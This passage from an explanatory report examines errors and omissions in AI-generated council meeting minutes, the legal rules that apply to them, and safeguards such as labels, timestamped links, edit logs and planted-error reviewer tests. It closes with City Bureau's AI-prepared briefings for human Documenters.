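If Mill Lane were in Britain, data protection law would let Doyle ask the council to correct a false statement about what he said, without needing a councilor to move an amendment under the approval procedure. Ruiz could do the same if the minutes credited her with a firm prediction she never made. The right covers inaccurate personal data, so it would be harder to use against an accurate summary that left out Doyle's objection.

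The AI Act's disclosure rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, exempt AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher would have to label a newsletter sent out unread, but not council minutes that an officer had checked. However, the Act sets no minimum for the review, and the social workers' habits show how much reviews can vary.

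None of the rules in the table sets a maximum error rate for AI minutes or requires anyone to compare a draft with the recording. Frontline bodies have been setting their own policies, which vary. Bruff said that some local authorities had banned AI transcription for statutory work, and that some police forces wouldn't allow it in joint meetings with social workers and children. The authorities that do allow it leave much to the individual social worker's judgment.

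### Practical measures and whether anyone has tested them

Labels are the most common of the cheaper safeguards available to publishers. Citizen Portal's *City staff to brief council on AI strategy* (2025), a report on a San Antonio, Texas, committee meeting, opens with the service's usual warning and refers readers to the video of the full meeting. The evidence on labels is discouraging, however. In the road-sign experiment, knowing that AI had written the summary did not protect readers.

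*First Impressions* (2026) found something similar among people reading product reviews. Most were skeptical of the AI summaries and said they relied more on user reviews. Yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as people ranked them that way, and they swayed even people who had marked them as unhelpful. A label works by making readers more skeptical, and these readers were already skeptical. Choosing a product is very different from judging a council's decision, but two quite different experiments have now had similar results. Labels are still worth having because readers are entitled to know what they are reading, but a publisher shouldn't count them as protection against errors.

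| Measure | How it could help | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Makes readers more cautious | Yes, in other settings, with no protective effect on memory |
| Timestamped links | Let readers check a line in seconds | No test found on meeting summaries |
| Edit log | Shows what the reviewer changed | Not as a safeguard, though researchers have used similar data |
| Error-report link | Lets people who attended correct the text | No published counts found |
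| Human-only drafting of contested items | Keeps AI errors out of the most disputed items | No test found |

A link to the exact moment in the video is probably the most useful of these, since the main obstacle to checking a summary is finding the right place in the recording. The Citizen Portal notice sends readers to the full video, and few people will search two hours of it for one sentence. But such links only help readers check what the summary includes. They wouldn't show that Okafor's speech is missing unless the publisher also listed every speaker with a link to each speech.

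Councils could learn more from edit logs than they may expect by comparing their AI drafts with the final minutes, as Zhou and colleagues did with doctors' notes. A log that shows no changes in 30 consecutive drafts would mean that either the software is excellent or nobody is reading the drafts, and the log alone can't show which.

Error reports depend on someone noticing the error, so they will mostly identify misspelled names and wrong figures. They are also slow. A publisher could at least make them more useful by posting dated corrections in the same place as the original.

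Having clerks draft the minutes for contested items without AI seems the safest option, and it would put their time where errors do the most harm. But human minutes also leave things out, and someone has to decide in advance which items are contested, which is difficult because a routine contract can become contentious halfway through a meeting. A simple rule, such as requiring human drafting after a split vote or whenever a resident speaks in opposition, would avoid most of the guesswork.

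A council could plant errors in draft summaries to test whether its reviewers catch them. Suppose a colleague puts ten false statements and ten omissions into drafts over several months, keeping a list, and the clerk catches nine of the false statements and three of the omissions. The clerk's overall rate is 60 percent, but the separate rates show that the clerk needs help with omissions. The colleague would have to correct whatever the clerk missed before the council published the drafts. Checking drafts against a list of speakers might help the clerk catch more omissions with little effort, and the council could repeat the test to find out whether it does.

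### AI before the meeting, people during it

City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago, runs a network of Documenters in more than 20 American cities. These residents are trained and paid to attend local government meetings and take notes. City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) describes the Contextualizer Brief, a tool that uses AI to prepare Documenters for a meeting but leaves them to write the account of it.

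The brief is a short memo on the public body, its regular speakers, the topics it has discussed recently and the jargon likely to come up. AI drafts it from the network's archive of more than 15,000 sets of past notes, and editors who know the subject correct it. City Bureau spent ten months designing it with Documenters and staff in Chicago, Detroit and Cleveland. One Documenter had complained that board members often don't give their names, so anyone covering a meeting remotely has to search a city website for the spelling while trying to listen. Speech software also has trouble with names, and documents helped it in the OSynth tests.

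An AI error does less harm in a brief prepared before a meeting than in a record produced afterward. If the brief names the wrong committee chair, the Documenter can see who actually runs the meeting. Editors also have time to check the brief, because nobody is waiting for it to find out how a vote went. And the person who writes the account has listened to the whole meeting and taken notes that don't depend on the software.

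The brief could still mislead. A Documenter who reads that a board has been quarreling over its budget may mistake an ordinary question for quarreling, as officials on the California coast complained that Coastie did. The archive also consists of human notes, so it lacks whatever the note-takers left out. City Bureau has published no comparison of notes taken with and without a brief, so it is plausible but unmeasured that the brief improves accuracy.

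The larger drawback is coverage, because someone has to attend every meeting, whereas Civic Sunlight can add one cheaply. City Bureau would not accept that the two serve the same purpose. Chong, in *Why AI will never replace Documenters*, argues that the program exists to give residents a way to get involved in local government as well as to produce records. That argument would hold even if AI summaries became perfectly accurate. But in a town with no reporter and no Documenters, the most useful thing a council can do is keep the recording online.
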